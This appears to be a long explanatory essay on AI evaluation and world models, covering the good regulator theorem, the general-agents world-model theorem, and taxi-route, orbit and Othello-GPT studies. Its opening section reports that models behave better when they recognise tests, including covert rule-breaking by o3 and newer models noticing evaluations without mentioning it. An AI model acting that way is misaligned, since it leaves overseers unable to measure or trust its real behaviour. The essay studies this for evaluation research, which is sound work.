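Suppose a model breaks a rule in 10% of the situations that it takes to be real and 1% of those that it takes to be tests. If it recognises 80% of tests, its testers will see it break the rule in

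$$0.8 \times 1\% + 0.2 \times 10\% = 2.8\%$$

of cases. In ordinary use, if it never suspects a test, the rate will be 10%. More tests of the same kind would only measure the 2.8% more precisely.

There is evidence that this happens to some extent. In September 2025, Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, and OpenAI reported that a new kind of training had cut covert rule-breaking by OpenAI's o3 model from 13% to 0.4% of test cases. But the models' written reasoning often showed that they knew they were being tested, and the researchers found that this awareness made covert behaviour less common. So part of the improvement may have come from this awareness, and the fall in ordinary use could be smaller.

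The problem persists in newer models. In safety documentation quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising evaluations than GPT-6 Astra had. Mowshowitz adds that the older model already recognised them often, sometimes without mentioning it. He expects future versions to recognise them always unless OpenAI changes course, a forecast that goes well beyond OpenAI's comparison. Unmentioned recognition is still a serious difficulty, because counting how often a model mentions being tested will then underestimate how often it recognises a test.

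How much it matters that a model can recognise a test depends on what the test is for. A model that recognises ARC-AGI-3 still has to work out how to play each game, and the most it can do differently is lose on purpose. But a test the model can recognise can't show whether it will follow a rule when nobody is checking, however many times the tester repeats it.

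## What successful behaviour proves about a world model

A test score describes only how an agent behaved on the tasks it was given. Several mathematical results are meant to show that any system that does its job well enough must have a model of its world, regardless of who built it or what is inside it. If they are right, a tester could establish that an agent has a world model from its behaviour alone.

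### What Conant and Ashby proved

The oldest of these results is in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (1970), by Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby, the builder of the homeostat. They concluded that anyone who designs a complex regulator has to make a model of what it regulates, and that a successful brain must do the same.

Suppose a caretaker looks after a hall. The weather $S$ is cold, mild or hot. The caretaker's action $R$ is to heat the hall, cool it or leave it alone, and the weather and the action together determine the temperature $Z$. Conant and Ashby call him an optimal regulator if the entropy of the outcomes,

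$$H(Z) = -\sum_z p(z)\log p(z),$$

is as low as it can be. Entropy measures how unpredictable the outcomes are, and it is zero if the hall always ends up at the same temperature.

The proof is short. Imagine that an optimal caretaker sometimes does different things in the same weather, with different results. He could then choose the action that leads to the commoner temperature more often, which would make the outcomes more predictable, so he was not optimal after all. Any variation in what he does must therefore make no difference to the temperature. He might toss a coin between a gas heater and an electric one, for example, and he could just as well stop tossing it. What remains is a rule that assigns one action to each kind of weather:

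$$h: S \to R.$$

Conant and Ashby call this rule a model of the weather. They accept that a caretaker who keeps tossing the coin is just as successful and is not a model, but they describe such regulators as unnecessarily complex. So even on their own terms, their claim about "every good regulator" applies only to the simplest of the best regulators. The proof also assumes that the regulator's action can depend on the state of the system, and that the probabilities of its states stay fixed, or at least change slowly.

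The larger problem is that the rule can contain very little. If the hall is so well insulated that it stays comfortable when left alone, the best caretaker does nothing in any weather. "Do nothing" is also a rule from weather to actions, so it counts as a model of the weather, even though it gives the same action for cold days and hot ones. Even the more useful rule (heat when it is cold, cool when it is hot) doesn't predict the weather. Low entropy also doesn't mean success in the ordinary sense, since a caretaker achieves it by always keeping the hall at exactly 40 degrees, which is far too hot for the audience.

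According to *a straightforward explanation of the good regulator theorem*, the original paper has over 1,700 citations, and people still debate whether it shows what its title says. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) reports complaints that its definitions are loose and its proof doesn't clearly support the headline. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) finds the theorem of little use for neural networks because its premises would rarely hold in practice. In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021), John Wentworth thinks the original paper may have the most misleading title and summary he has seen on a mathematics paper, because a model usually reconstructs a system's variables and the proof doesn't require the regulator to do that. In his repaired version, a limit on how much information can pass through the regulator forces it to build an internal model. A student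 allowed one page of notes in an exam is in a similar position, because she has to work out how the subject fits together instead of copying out the textbook.

*From Maps to Metabolism* (2026), a critique of computational theories of mind, still accepts the slogan that regulation requires an internal model, and says that a thermostat contains one. If even a thermostat has a model in this sense, learning that a system has one tells us very little about the system.

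### Agents that can pursue many goals

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a much stronger result by requiring much more of the agent. The agent has to do well at a great many different jobs in the same environment, while the caretaker had only one.

The environment has a finite number of states. The agent always sees which state it is in and has at least two actions to choose from. If it takes action $a$ in state $s$, the next state is $s'$ with probability $P(s' \mid s, a)$, and these probabilities never change. The agent can eventually get from any state to any other. Richens and colleagues define a world model as an estimate $\hat P(s' \mid s,a)$ of these probabilities with limited error, which matches how this report has used the term so far.

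A simple goal is to reach a certain state or take a certain action, either now, at the next step or eventually. Simple goals combine into sequences, and a larger goal may consist of one sequence or a choice of several. For example, a maintenance robot might have to carry out a series of repairs on a machine, each with the right result, or find an engineer and tell him about the fault. The depth $n$ of a goal is the number of simple goals in its longest sequence.

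The agent is a goal-conditioned policy, which means that its next action depends on the goal it has received as well as on what has happened so far. It need not be perfect. For every goal up to depth $n$, its chance of success must be at least

$$(1-\delta) \times \text{the best chance any agent could have}.$$

If the regret bound $\delta$ is 0.1 and the best possible robot would succeed 80% of the time, the robot being tested must succeed at least 72% of the time. Richens and colleagues assume that the agent doesn't act at random, but nothing else about how it works or how it was trained.

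They prove that the policy of any such agent determines an estimate of every transition probability, with an error of at most

$$\left|\hat P - P\right| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

Planning derives a policy from a world model and a goal. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the goal from a policy and a world model. This theorem covers the remaining case, which is inferring the world model from the policy and the goals.

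### Reading a probability off an agent's choices

The proof gives a procedure for doing this. Suppose a stiff switch lights a lamp on 70% of presses, and the lamp soon goes out again. A tester who doesn't know the figure wants to learn it from the agent. She gives the agent a goal it can achieve in two ways: the lamp lights at most $k$ times in the next 100 presses, or it lights more than $k$ times. The agent has to commit to one of these with its first move, by stepping left for "at most $k$" or right for "more than $k$".

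Once the agent has chosen a side, it can only go to the switch and press it 100 times, so its chance of success depends on that choice.

| $k$ | At most $k$ | More than $k$ | First move of an optimal agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 68 | 37% | 63% | Right |
| 69 | 45% | 55% | Right |
| 70 | 54% | 46% | Left |
| 71 | 62% | 38% | Left |

As the tester raises $k$ from 0 to 100, an optimal agent steps right until $k$ reaches 70 and left from then on. The switch happens at the median number of successes, and a median of 70 in 100 means that the lamp lights with a probability between about 0.694 and 0.704. The tester needs only the agent's first move for each value of $k$, so she never has to watch a press. She can repeat the procedure for every other action, state and result to get the whole set of probabilities.

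A less capable agent gives a less precise answer. If $\delta$ is 0.2, the agent may choose the worse side when it is at least 80% as good as the better one. The two sides are that close at $k = 69$ and $k = 70$, but not at 68 or 71, so the agent's choice could change at 69, 70 or 71.

The general formula allows a larger error because it has to cover every environment and every agent that meets the conditions. With $P = 0.7$, $\delta = 0.1$ and $n - 1 = 100$, the permitted error is nearly 7 percentage points. Longer goals reduce it. Even if $\delta = 0.9$, so that the agent needs to achieve only a tenth of the best possible success rate, the probability can be recovered from its behaviour to within about 2 points when $n - 1$ is 10,000. For rare events, the formula guarantees very little. If a brake fails once in a thousand stops and $n - 1$ is 100, the permitted error is about four and a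 half times the probability of failure, even with a perfect agent. An agent could therefore meet the standard and have almost no information about the brake's failures.

Richens and colleagues tried a simplified version of the procedure on agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. They trained the agents on records of random behaviour, giving some agents longer records than others. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the regret bound did not hold and the theorem's guarantee did not apply. The procedure still recovered the probabilities with a low average error. The error fell as the agents learned to handle deeper goals, at about the rate one would expect from the theorem. This is encouraging, but the environment was far simpler than a kitchen or a website, and the agents could see all of it.

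### An agent that looks one step ahead

The theorem gives no useful result for goals with a depth of one, and Richens and colleagues show that a better proof would not change this. Their argument uses myopic agents, which pursue only the immediate result of their next action. No procedure can derive any limits on the transition probabilities from a myopic agent, even if the agent is perfect.

If button A lights a lamp 70% of the time and button B 20%, an agent that wants light at the next step presses A. It would also press A if the figures were 99% and 1%, or 3% and 2%. It has to rank the buttons correctly, but beyond that ranking, the size of the probabilities doesn't affect its choice. The size matters when the agent has to compare plans with several steps, such as a short route with one unreliable door and a long route with two fairly reliable ones.

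So success doesn't always require a world model. An insect could do very well without one by responding to each situation with whatever usually works best at the next moment. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that intelligent behaviour is possible without internal models, because an agent can keep consulting the world itself. The theorem counts against this claim for agents that can pursue many long and unfamiliar goals, but not for simpler ones.

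### Agents that toss coins or cannot see

Two of the assumptions are unrealistic, because many AI agents choose partly at random and hardly any see the complete state of their world. Cifuentes (2026) removes both assumptions in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*.

If an agent acts partly at random, the tester has to find out which way it steps more than half the time. The procedure then works only if $\delta$ is below one half. An agent that tosses a fair coin at the start, whatever the goal, succeeds with the stiff switch exactly 50% of the time on average, because the chances of the two sides add up to 100%. That is at least half of the best possible chance, so the agent satisfies the bound with $\delta = 0.5$ and the tester learns nothing from it. When $\delta$ is below one half, the error still shrinks as the number of presses grows,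 though the guarantee is a little weaker. For 100 presses with $\delta = 0.1$, Cifuentes's formula allows an error of about 7.4 points.

Cifuentes points out that the extension to agents with limited sight is much stranger. It holds even if the agent sees nothing. Suppose a blindfolded agent wanders around pressing things at random. There is no time limit, so it will eventually press the stiff switch 100 times, and the lamp will light about 70 times whether or not the agent ever finds out. Random wandering therefore works as well as any other method. Only the agent's first step, to the left or right, can be correct or incorrect, and a blind agent that always chooses correctly must carry the information that the lamp lights 70% of the time.

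But the agent could hardly have learned this from its own experience. Someone must have built the information in, or selected the agent by results it couldn't see. The puzzle arises because the goals refer to the real state of the lamp. If they referred only to what the agent can observe, an agent to which everything looks the same wouldn't need to know anything about the room. A penalty for slowness might also undermine the result, since wandering at random would no longer be the best policy. So it is still unclear what competence proves about an agent that sees only part of its world and has to achieve goals it can recognise.

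Cifuentes also simplifies the goals. "Exactly 70 successes in 100" covers an enormous number of sequences, and an agent might struggle to make sense of it, so he compares a run of successes with a run of failures instead. With the stiff switch, the chance of three successes in a row is $0.7^3 = 34\%$, the chance of one failure is 30%, and the chance of four successes in a row is 24%. An optimal agent would therefore aim for three successes rather than one failure, but for one failure rather than four successes. Those two choices place the probability of success between about 0.68 and 0.72. Longer runs narrow the range further, but the agent then has to choose correctly between very unlikely results. Ten failures in a row would happen about once in 170,000 attempts, and few real agents are likely to judge such odds reliably.

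### Beliefs that an observer supplies

*A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) keeps Conant and Ashby's modest idea of regulation, in which an agent has to do only one job, and changes what it means to have a model. The theorem covers every successful regulator, though the model depends partly on the observer.

Suppose a thermostat turns its heater on when it reads 19 degrees or less and off when it reads 21 or more. In between, it leaves the heater as it is. The room warms by one degree at each step with the heater on and cools by one degree with it off. An observer decides that the thermostat's job is to keep the room between 19 and 21. She then looks for a set of situations from which the thermostat and room never leave that range. Here there are four:

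$$R = \{(\text{on}, 19),\ (\text{on}, 20),\ (\text{off}, 20),\ (\text{off}, 21)\}.$$

If they start in one of these situations, they will always stay in this set. The observer can now read $R$ as a list of beliefs. When the thermostat is on, she takes it to believe that the room is at 19 or 20 degrees, because $R$ pairs those temperatures with "on". When it is off, she takes it to believe that the room is at 20 or 21.

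These beliefs also change as a sensible person's would. Someone who thought the room was at 19 or 20, and then heated it for one step, would expect 20 or 21. If she then read 21 on the thermometer, she would conclude that the room was at 21. The thermostat switches off at that reading, and its new "belief" is that the room is at 20 or 21. This belief is true but less precise than hers. Virgo and colleagues allow for this loss of precision by letting the agent forget things.

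An agent can keep its world within chosen limits exactly when an observer can interpret it as holding beliefs about its environment, updating them consistently in response to what it senses, and always believing that its goal is being met. This theorem applies whether the goal concerns the agent's surroundings or its own body, so it also covers an animal that regulates its blood temperature.

The theorem covers a doorstop too. A doorstop has only one state, so the observer must credit it with a single unchanging belief, roughly that the door is somewhere acceptable. Virgo and colleagues call this a trivial model and do not recommend taking it seriously. They contrast it with a detective who looks for clues, questions witnesses and rules out suspects. Her internal state changes with the evidence in complicated ways, and the beliefs that the theorem attributes to her would reflect what she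 really knows. Most of the robots and simulated creatures that seem to manage without a model fall between the doorstop and the detective.

The observer has to decide where the agent ends, what it is trying to do and which set of situations to use. A second observer might think the thermostat's job is only to keep the room between 17 and 23 degrees. If she uses the largest set that stays within those limits, she will say that the same thermostat, when it is on, believes the room is somewhere between 17 and 22. Virgo and colleagues add that the choice isn't arbitrary, because an interpretation works only if the system behaves in the pattern it requires.

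The observer also supplies the supposed knowledge that heating makes a room warmer, because she assumes that the agent's model of the room matches how the room actually behaves. This is where the theorem differs most from the one about general agents. A thermostat has one job, so nobody can give it a hundred different goals to see where its choices change. Its behaviour is consistent with a belief that the heater adds one degree per step, but it would behave the same way if the heater added half a degree. In contrast, if the lamp lit 60% of the time, the agent at the stiff switch would have to choose differently or fail.

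### Information carried and a model consulted

Three agents could always make the same first move when the tester asks about the stiff switch. The first stores 0.7 and calculates the chances of the two options. The second keeps a very long record of past presses, divides it into blocks of a hundred and counts the blocks with more than $k$ successes. The third has a list of 101 entries, one for each value of $k$, with "right" in the first 70 and "left" in the other 31.

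The tester's procedure gives the same answer for all the agents. Each agent's policy contains the information that the lamp lights about 70% of the time. In the list, this information is in the position where the entries change from "right" to "left", and the number 0.7 appears nowhere. Nothing in the third agent uses a model to decide what to do, but whoever wrote the list may have used one, as with the people who compiled Block's list of conversations.

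Competence over enough goals therefore shows what information a policy carries, but not the format of that information or whether the system consults a separate store of it when it acts. Richens and colleagues say their theorem proves that the policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses one to plan. They also write that the agent must have *learned* its model, but the proof doesn't require this, since an agent built with the right list would also pass.

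An experimenter could tell the agents apart by altering them. Changing the first agent's stored number to 0.8 would change its choices for many values of $k$ at once. The agent would also start to prefer four successes in a row to one failure, even though nothing specific to that goal had been altered. Changing one entry in the list would change only one choice. When one alteration changes several behaviours together, it is the same kind of evidence as damage that impairs both a rat's detours and its shortcuts.

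A tester who can't look inside an agent has to argue from its size. Cifuentes notes that the number of possible goals grows doubly exponentially with depth, so no physical list could have an entry for every goal at great depth. If a fairly small agent does well on deep goals that the tester picks unpredictably from the full range, it must be using the same information for many of them, for the reasons Shieber gives about conversation. The 101 goals in the basic procedure are much too few to show this. Size also wouldn't help distinguish the agent with the stored number from one with a modest record of past presses.

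Much of the confusion comes from the term "world model", which researchers apply to everything from video generators to robot controllers. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) suggests thinking of a single probability distribution over what an agent does and what it then observes. Within that distribution, a policy gives the probability of the next action given what has happened so far, and a model of the environment's dynamics gives the probability of what the agent will observe if it takes a given action. The two are closely related, but the policy doesn't usually determine the dynamics model, as the myopic agent shows. People sometimes say that a policy implicitly contains a world model, and the theorem about general agents identifies conditions under which it does.

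### What the rival views gain

Someone who holds the behaviour-control view might welcome this theorem, because it makes having a world model, in one respectable sense, a fact about an agent's policy that can be established without examining the agent's internals. It also answers the complaint that behaviour can never show anything about what a system knows.

But the theorem has little to do with control of behaviour change. The agent's policy may be completely fixed. It acts differently when given different goals, but a goal is an input, so these differences are only responses to input. Conversely, the homeostat controls changes in its own behaviour, and nothing in the theorem suggests it has a world model. The theorem shows that behaviour can reveal one kind of knowledge, but it gives no reason to define cognition by behaviour.

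The representational view does a little better. Its supporters have long argued that flexible behaviour needs internal information about the world, and this has now been proved for very flexible agents. The same procedure can also reveal an agent's mistakes, which matters because a representation must be capable of error. Richens and colleagues show that if an agent is competent by the standard of its own model, the procedure recovers that model even if it is false. An agent that wrongly takes the lamp to light 80% of the time will change sides at $k = 80$ and often fail as a result.

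However, the agent with the list also satisfies the theorem, and it is doubtful that any of its 101 entries represents a probability. Even if every general agent had representations, Ramsey's objection to including them in the definition of cognition would still apply, and myopic agents could manage without them.

The theorem also does not justify inferring a world model from a high score on ARC-AGI-3. In those games the agent works out and pursues a single goal, whereas the theorem requires agents that do well at many different goals in the same environment. A tester could come closer to meeting this requirement by asking an agent that has cleared FT09 to do other things with the same tiles, such as breaking exactly two of the rules or reaching a given pattern in the fewest moves. Many of the theorem's difficulties with probability would disappear, because every transition in a game with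 fixed rules has a probability of 0 or 1, and the formula allows no error for those values. The agent would still have to see the complete state of the game and succeed at a suitable range of goals.

### Why a world model may not be understanding

*Beyond World Models* (Gupta and Pruthi, 2025) argues that having a world model and consulting it would still fall short of understanding the world as people do. The paper disputes the idea that understanding consists in having internal states that track objects and predict how they will change. It does not deny that AI systems can understand things.

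Their first example, from Douglas Hofstadter, is a computer made of dominoes that spring back up after they fall. To find out whether 641 is prime, someone puts 641 dominoes in a row at the input and tips the first one. Chains of falling dominoes then test one possible divisor after another. If any divides 641, the dominoes fall along one path, and if none does, they fall along another. Suppose someone points to a domino on the first path and asks why it never falls. A person with a perfect model of the dominoes could answer that none of its neighbours fell, and give the same answer for the neighbours, but a much better answer is that 641 is prime.

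Their second example is mathematical proof. A reader can check that each line of a proof follows from the ones before and still not see why anyone would write those lines in that order. Henri Poincaré observed that most people don't feel they have understood a proof until they can see this. Many mathematicians can easily verify Don Zagier's one-sentence proof that certain prime numbers are always the sum of two squares, but struggle to understand it. Gupta and Pruthi say that someone who understood it could point out the crucial step, explain why the construction was a natural one to try, and outline the strategy. A model that tracks only which lines follow from which can't do any of these things.

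They take their last example from Karl Popper. Niels Bohr proposed in 1913 that the electrons in an atom can occupy only certain orbits and jump between them. A person could picture this perfectly and predict every jump without knowing that Bohr was trying to explain why atoms give out light at a few sharp frequencies. On Popper's account she wouldn't understand the theory, because she wouldn't know what problem it solved.

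Gupta and Pruthi reject the obvious reply, which is to put "641 is prime" into the world model as one of its states. They argue that if a model may contain anything, no evidence could count against the claim that understanding is having a world model. The theory would also be circular, since someone would have to put the understanding into the states first. When Gupta and Pruthi submitted the paper to an AI conference, a reviewer objected that their own argument was circular, because they had defined world models narrowly and then found that world models so defined left something out.

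The reviewer has a point about the dominoes. Knowing that 641 is prime makes the explanation satisfying, but it also lets someone predict the result without following the dominoes, and predict what a machine made of gears would do if it ran the same test. A tester could check whether a system has this knowledge by asking it to predict what the gear machine will do, so including primality in the model need not make the theory untestable. The reply works less well for Bohr. He wanted to explain spectral lines, but adding that piece of the history of physics to a model of the atom would not improve any prediction about electrons.

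Their argument separates understanding from prediction but not from behaviour. Pointing out the crucial step of a proof, explaining why it was a natural thing to try and outlining the strategy are all things a person does when asked. A student who had memorised a good commentary on Zagier's proof could do all three without understanding it, so an examiner would learn more by giving her a new proof with no published commentary.

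## What behavioural tests and internal evidence have shown about trained AI systems

Researchers test whether a neural network can apply what it has learned to a task it wasn't trained on. They train it on one task, such as predicting a taxi's next turn, and then give it a related task that should be easy for a system with a model of the city. Other researchers look for the model inside the network by reading or changing its activations. The two methods can lead to different conclusions about whether the same network has such a model.

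### Taxi routes without a street map

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained networks on directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. Each set of directions lists, in order, the origin, the destination, the compass direction of each stretch of road and an end marker. The networks never saw the street map, which has 4,580 intersections, and learned only to predict the next item in a set of directions.

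The researchers used three kinds of training route: the shortest ones, the shortest ones after random changes to street lengths (to imitate traffic), and random wanderings. The networks had between 89 million and 1.5 billion weights, which is small for a language model today, and they did nothing except give directions. For pairs of places that had not appeared together in training, they produced legal routes 96% to 99% of the time. The network trained on shortest routes gave the shortest possible route 97% of the time.

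Suggesting legal moves is weaker evidence of a map of the board than it seems. In a game of Connect Four with 1,000 rows, played until the board is full, a program that picks one of the seven columns at random would suggest a legal move in more than 99% of positions, yet it has no information about the board. Two quite different positions can allow the same moves for hundreds of turns, until a column fills up in one but not the other.

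So Vafa and colleagues looked at longer continuations. Suppose two routes $s_1$ and $s_2$ reach the same intersection on the way to the same destination. What a driver can do next no longer depends on how she got there. If $L(s)$ is the set of continuations that a network allows after route $s$ (they required a probability above 1% for each turn), a network with the right map should therefore have

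$$L(s_1) = L(s_2).$$

They call this compression. Their other measure, distinction, uses routes that lead to different places, so some continuations are legal from one place but not the other. Distinction recall is the share of these continuations that the network allows only after the right route.

They also added detours. At each turn, with a fixed probability, they replaced the network's choice with a random legal one, and the network continued from there.

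| Training routes | Probe finds the current intersection | Compression | Distinction recall | Valid routes, 1% detours | 10% detours | 50% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 91% | 0.10 | 0.20 | 69% | 8% | 0% |
| Shortest, with traffic | 92% | 0.05 | 0.24 | 52% | 3% | 0% |
| Random | 99% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 99% | 100% | 97% |

The fall to 69% is worse than it looks. The training data for the network in the top row contains 120 million items in 2.9 million routes, so an average route has about 38 turns. With a 1% chance of a detour at each turn, the share of such routes with no detour at all is

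$$0.99^{38} \approx 68\%.$$

This estimate is rough because routes vary in length, but it suggests that the network failed almost every time it had to take even one detour. The network resembles a rat that has stored one turn for each junction.

The low compression and distinction scores in the top two rows could result from training on efficient routes. A network that has seen only such routes should give a low probability to a turn that leads the wrong way, even if the street exists, and these measures count that as a missing street. The illegal turns after detours are harder to explain this way, because they are mistakes by any standard. The network trained on random routes also had no reason to avoid inefficient turns, yet it passed the compression test only half the time.

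The researchers then tried to draw that network's map from 6,400 of its routes. They used real streets wherever they could and invented one only when a route couldn't be drawn without it. The map had streets that ran in impossible directions and flyovers that crossed other streets. Occasional errors don't explain this, because when the researchers added random errors to correct routes at the same rate as the network's own, the resulting map was much closer to Manhattan's real layout.

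But the same network reached its destination 97% of the time when half its turns were chosen for it. The drawing shows what streets would have to exist for all the network's routes to be legal, and nobody found that drawing inside the network. A person who gave such good directions would surely count as knowing the city, perhaps with some strange gaps.

A different kind of training can reduce the gaps. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) trained a network on the same taxi data, but also trained it to predict its own next internal state. That network scored 0.71 on a similar measure of compression, and the map reconstructed from it was closer to the real one. So the failures above don't show that networks of this type can't learn a street map.

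Vafa and colleagues found the same weakness in general language models of the time, using puzzles about three people in three seats. "Ann is in seat 1 and Bob is in seat 2" describes the same arrangement as "Ann is in seat 1 and Cal is in seat 3", so the same further statements are consistent with both. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues fixed the whole arrangement, but it scored only 0.21 on compression, which tests whether a model accepts the same further statements in such cases. The eight models' compression scores ranged from 0.08 to 0.53.

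### From orbits to forces

Kepler could predict where a planet would be. Newton's laws gave the same orbits and also let people calculate things that Kepler's laws could not give them, such as how strongly the sun pulls on the planet. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network that predicts orbits has learned Newton's laws.

They trained a network with 109 million weights on the positions of planets in ten million simulated solar systems. Its predictions for new systems were almost perfect, with an $R^2$ above 0.9999, where 1 means no error. They then trained it a little further on forces. For our own solar system, they supplied the correct force at 1% of the points in each orbit and asked the network to fill in the rest. The idea is that anyone who fills in missing values has to go beyond the data, and the way they do so reveals what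 they take the world to be like. A network that had recovered Newton's mechanics should fill them in by something close to

$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}.$$

The network's answers were poor. In a larger version with 10,000 solar systems, the researchers searched for a formula that matched the network's predictions on each of five samples of systems, and got five different formulas. One was $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, which doesn't depend on distance. When they replaced the network with a simple predictor that had access to the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search found Newton's law all five times.

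Vafa and colleagues describe the network as behaving as if it had a different law for each sample. It may have had no law at all, since a program that must fit a formula to poor predictions will produce one, and probably a different one each time.

A light planet's mass hardly affects its orbit, so a network that saw only orbits could not know the mass, which is needed to calculate the force. This could make the test unfair. In the larger version, the researchers therefore supplied two of the true forces for every system in the test, which is enough to determine the effect of the masses. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where each mass does affect the motion. That network's formula was $m_1/e^r$, which is still wrong.

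If a world model is information about how an environment changes, the network still has an excellent one, because it predicts the planets' positions almost perfectly. But it lacks a model that it can apply to a new question about the same planets. Many people would expect a world model to allow this, and the map hypothesis predicted it for rats.

A smaller experiment with three general models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) also gave mostly poor results. Each model received 450 positions of a planet with ten force values and had to supply the others. The models weren't told that the values were forces. Models of this kind can state Newton's law on request, so their limitation was probably a failure to recognise that the law applied, not a lack of information about gravity.

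### Exploring first and answering later

Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries*, gave people and general AI models the same kind of test. Their protocol is called WorldTest, and the benchmark they built with it, AutumnBench, contains 43 small grid worlds. Some are like old arcade games, and others imitate things such as growing plants. A player explores a world without any goal or reward, and can reset it at any time. When the player chooses to stop, it takes one of three tests:

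- It watches a scene with parts hidden and picks the missing piece from six options.
- It plays on in a version of the world where one of the rules changes at some point, and reports when.
- It brings part of the grid into a given pattern, with no resets.

This makes 129 problems. The score depends only on behaviour, but it is harder to earn with a fixed routine than an ordinary game score, because there is nothing to win during exploration.

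The human score, drawn from 517 participants, was higher than those of all five models in every world and on every kind of test. Twenty people attempted each problem, and Warrier and colleagues used the 80th-percentile score as the human score because they thought that many low scores came from lack of effort. On a problem that a player either solves or doesn't, the human score is therefore full marks if at least five of the twenty succeed. If all twenty guessed among the six options, this would happen about 23% of the time, while a single guess succeeds 17% of the time. Each model had only one attempt. The models also received each grid as lists of colour names, whereas people watched it move on a screen.

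These differences favour the people, but they probably don't account for the whole gap, which remained large under every prompt the researchers tried. People and models also explored differently. Resets made up about an eighth of people's distinct actions, and waiting to see what would happen made up about another eighth. For every model, the two together came to less than 7%. Claude 4 Sonnet never used the reset in 31 of the 43 worlds. After a reset, people tended to repeat much of what they had just done, as if to change one thing and compare the results. The models did this much less. When a test contradicted a rule the models had worked out, they often kept the rule anyway.

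The models in this study date from 2025. Newer ones score much higher on ARC-AGI-3, which tests how well a model learns unfamiliar games by playing them, so the ranking may well have changed. But clearing a game level is a different task from answering AutumnBench's questions, and a model could improve faster at one than at the other.

Even with better models, the test would also be limited because players know in advance which kind of question they will face and explore afresh for each problem. A player could therefore collect only the information needed to answer that question. The theorem on general agents requires success at many goals in a single world. A tester could come closer to that requirement by letting players explore once, then asking all three questions without having announced them.

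### A board inside Othello-GPT

The best-known search for a world model inside a network used the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares, and a player who traps a line of the opponent's discs turns them over. A move is legal only if it turns over at least one disc, so the legal moves depend on who holds which squares. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move from the moves so far. Its training data listed only the squares where players had put their discs, not the state of the board.

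They then trained probes to read the state of each square from the network's activations. Probes that could combine activations in complicated ways did this well, which shows that the activations carried information about the board. Linear probes, which only multiply each activation by a number and add up the results, did much worse.

Neel Nanda and colleagues later discovered why. The linear probes had been looking for black and white discs, but the network codes each disc as belonging either to the player about to move or to the opponent ("mine" and "yours"). Let $m$ be $+1$ for mine and $-1$ for yours, and let $t$ be $+1$ when black is about to move and $-1$ when white is. The colour of the disc, with $+1$ for black and $-1$ for white, is then

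$$c = m\,t.$$

A linear probe can recover $m$ but can't multiply it by $t$, so it can't recover the colour. The network's coding suits its task because the network predicts moves for both players, and the rule for a legal move is the same for both when stated in terms of "mine" and "yours".

Friedman and Duede take this as a warning that probes reflect the concepts researchers bring. A researcher who had tried only linear probes for black and white might have concluded that the network did not represent the board. Probes for truth face the same problem, since they may be detecting what experts widely accept rather than what is true.

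### Present but not used

Even when a probe finds the right property, the network may not use it. In the taxi study, a probe could identify the current intersection more than 90% of the time in networks that got lost after one detour. Those networks' activations carried their location, but the networks could not make general use of it.

Vafa and colleagues add that a probe may recover several different descriptions of the state from the same activations. The probe can't show which of them the network relies on.

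Researchers can test whether a model uses a piece of information by changing its activations and measuring the effect on its output. Millière and Buckner describe an example from grammar. After "The keys to the cabinet", a language model should give "are" a higher probability than "is". When researchers erased the information about singular and plural from a model's activations, the model became worse at choosing the verb. This showed that the model had been using the information, which a probe alone could not have established.

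Li and colleagues did something similar with Othello-GPT. They kept the list of moves the same and changed the activations until the probe classified a certain disc as belonging to the other side. The network then predicted moves that would be legal on the altered board, even when no legal game could produce that board. Such boards could not have appeared in training, so the network must have computed the legal moves from something like a representation of the board.

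This evidence is strong, but it shows only that the network uses this information about the board to predict legal moves, not that it would use it for anything else. A large enough intervention can also push a network into a state that never occurs in normal use, and what it does there may reveal little about how it normally works.

In 2024, Vafa and colleagues applied the behavioural tests of compression and distinction to both networks from Li's study, which had looked alike on earlier checks, including a probe. The network trained on artificially generated games did well on both tests and kept producing nearly perfect games after detours. The one trained on championship games did badly on both and failed as soon as the researchers introduced detours.

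In 2025, Vafa and colleagues trained networks on Othello and tested how they learned a new task. They gave each board a random label, 0 or 1, and trained a network on a hundred examples. A network that relies on the board state should give the same label to two sequences of moves that lead to the same board. On this measure, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, a transformer already trained on Othello scored 0.70, and one with no Othello training scored 0.71. But Othello training helped a great deal with other tasks, such as telling which colour had more discs, where it raised accuracy from 75% to 96%.

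They also trained networks to reconstruct the whole board. The networks often got squares wrong, but the wrong board frequently allowed exactly the same moves as the right one. These networks seem to have kept track of as much of the board as they needed to predict moves. Some internal evidence supports this. Other researchers found that an Othello network used what they call "bags of heuristics", many separate rules of thumb, rather than a single coherent model.

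Othello networks carry information about the board and, in at least one case, use it. How complete that information is depends on the network and its training, and how far a network can apply it to a new task depends on the task. Neither probes nor game scores would have shown all of this.

### Does interpretability need behaviour?

Friedman and Duede argue that researchers need to combine internal evidence about a model's mental states with much more behavioural evidence than they usually do. Their main example is that current probes can't distinguish what a model believes from what it accepts for some purpose, as a barrister may accept that her client is honest.

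They compare this with a case from neuroscience. Weakly electric fish produce an electrical field, and when two meet, each adjusts its field to avoid jamming the other's. Scientists studied this response by applying signals to the whole fish. They realised only after watching the fish catch prey that signals over the whole body usually come from other fish, whereas prey produces a signal over a small area. They then applied signals to a small area and discovered a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed.

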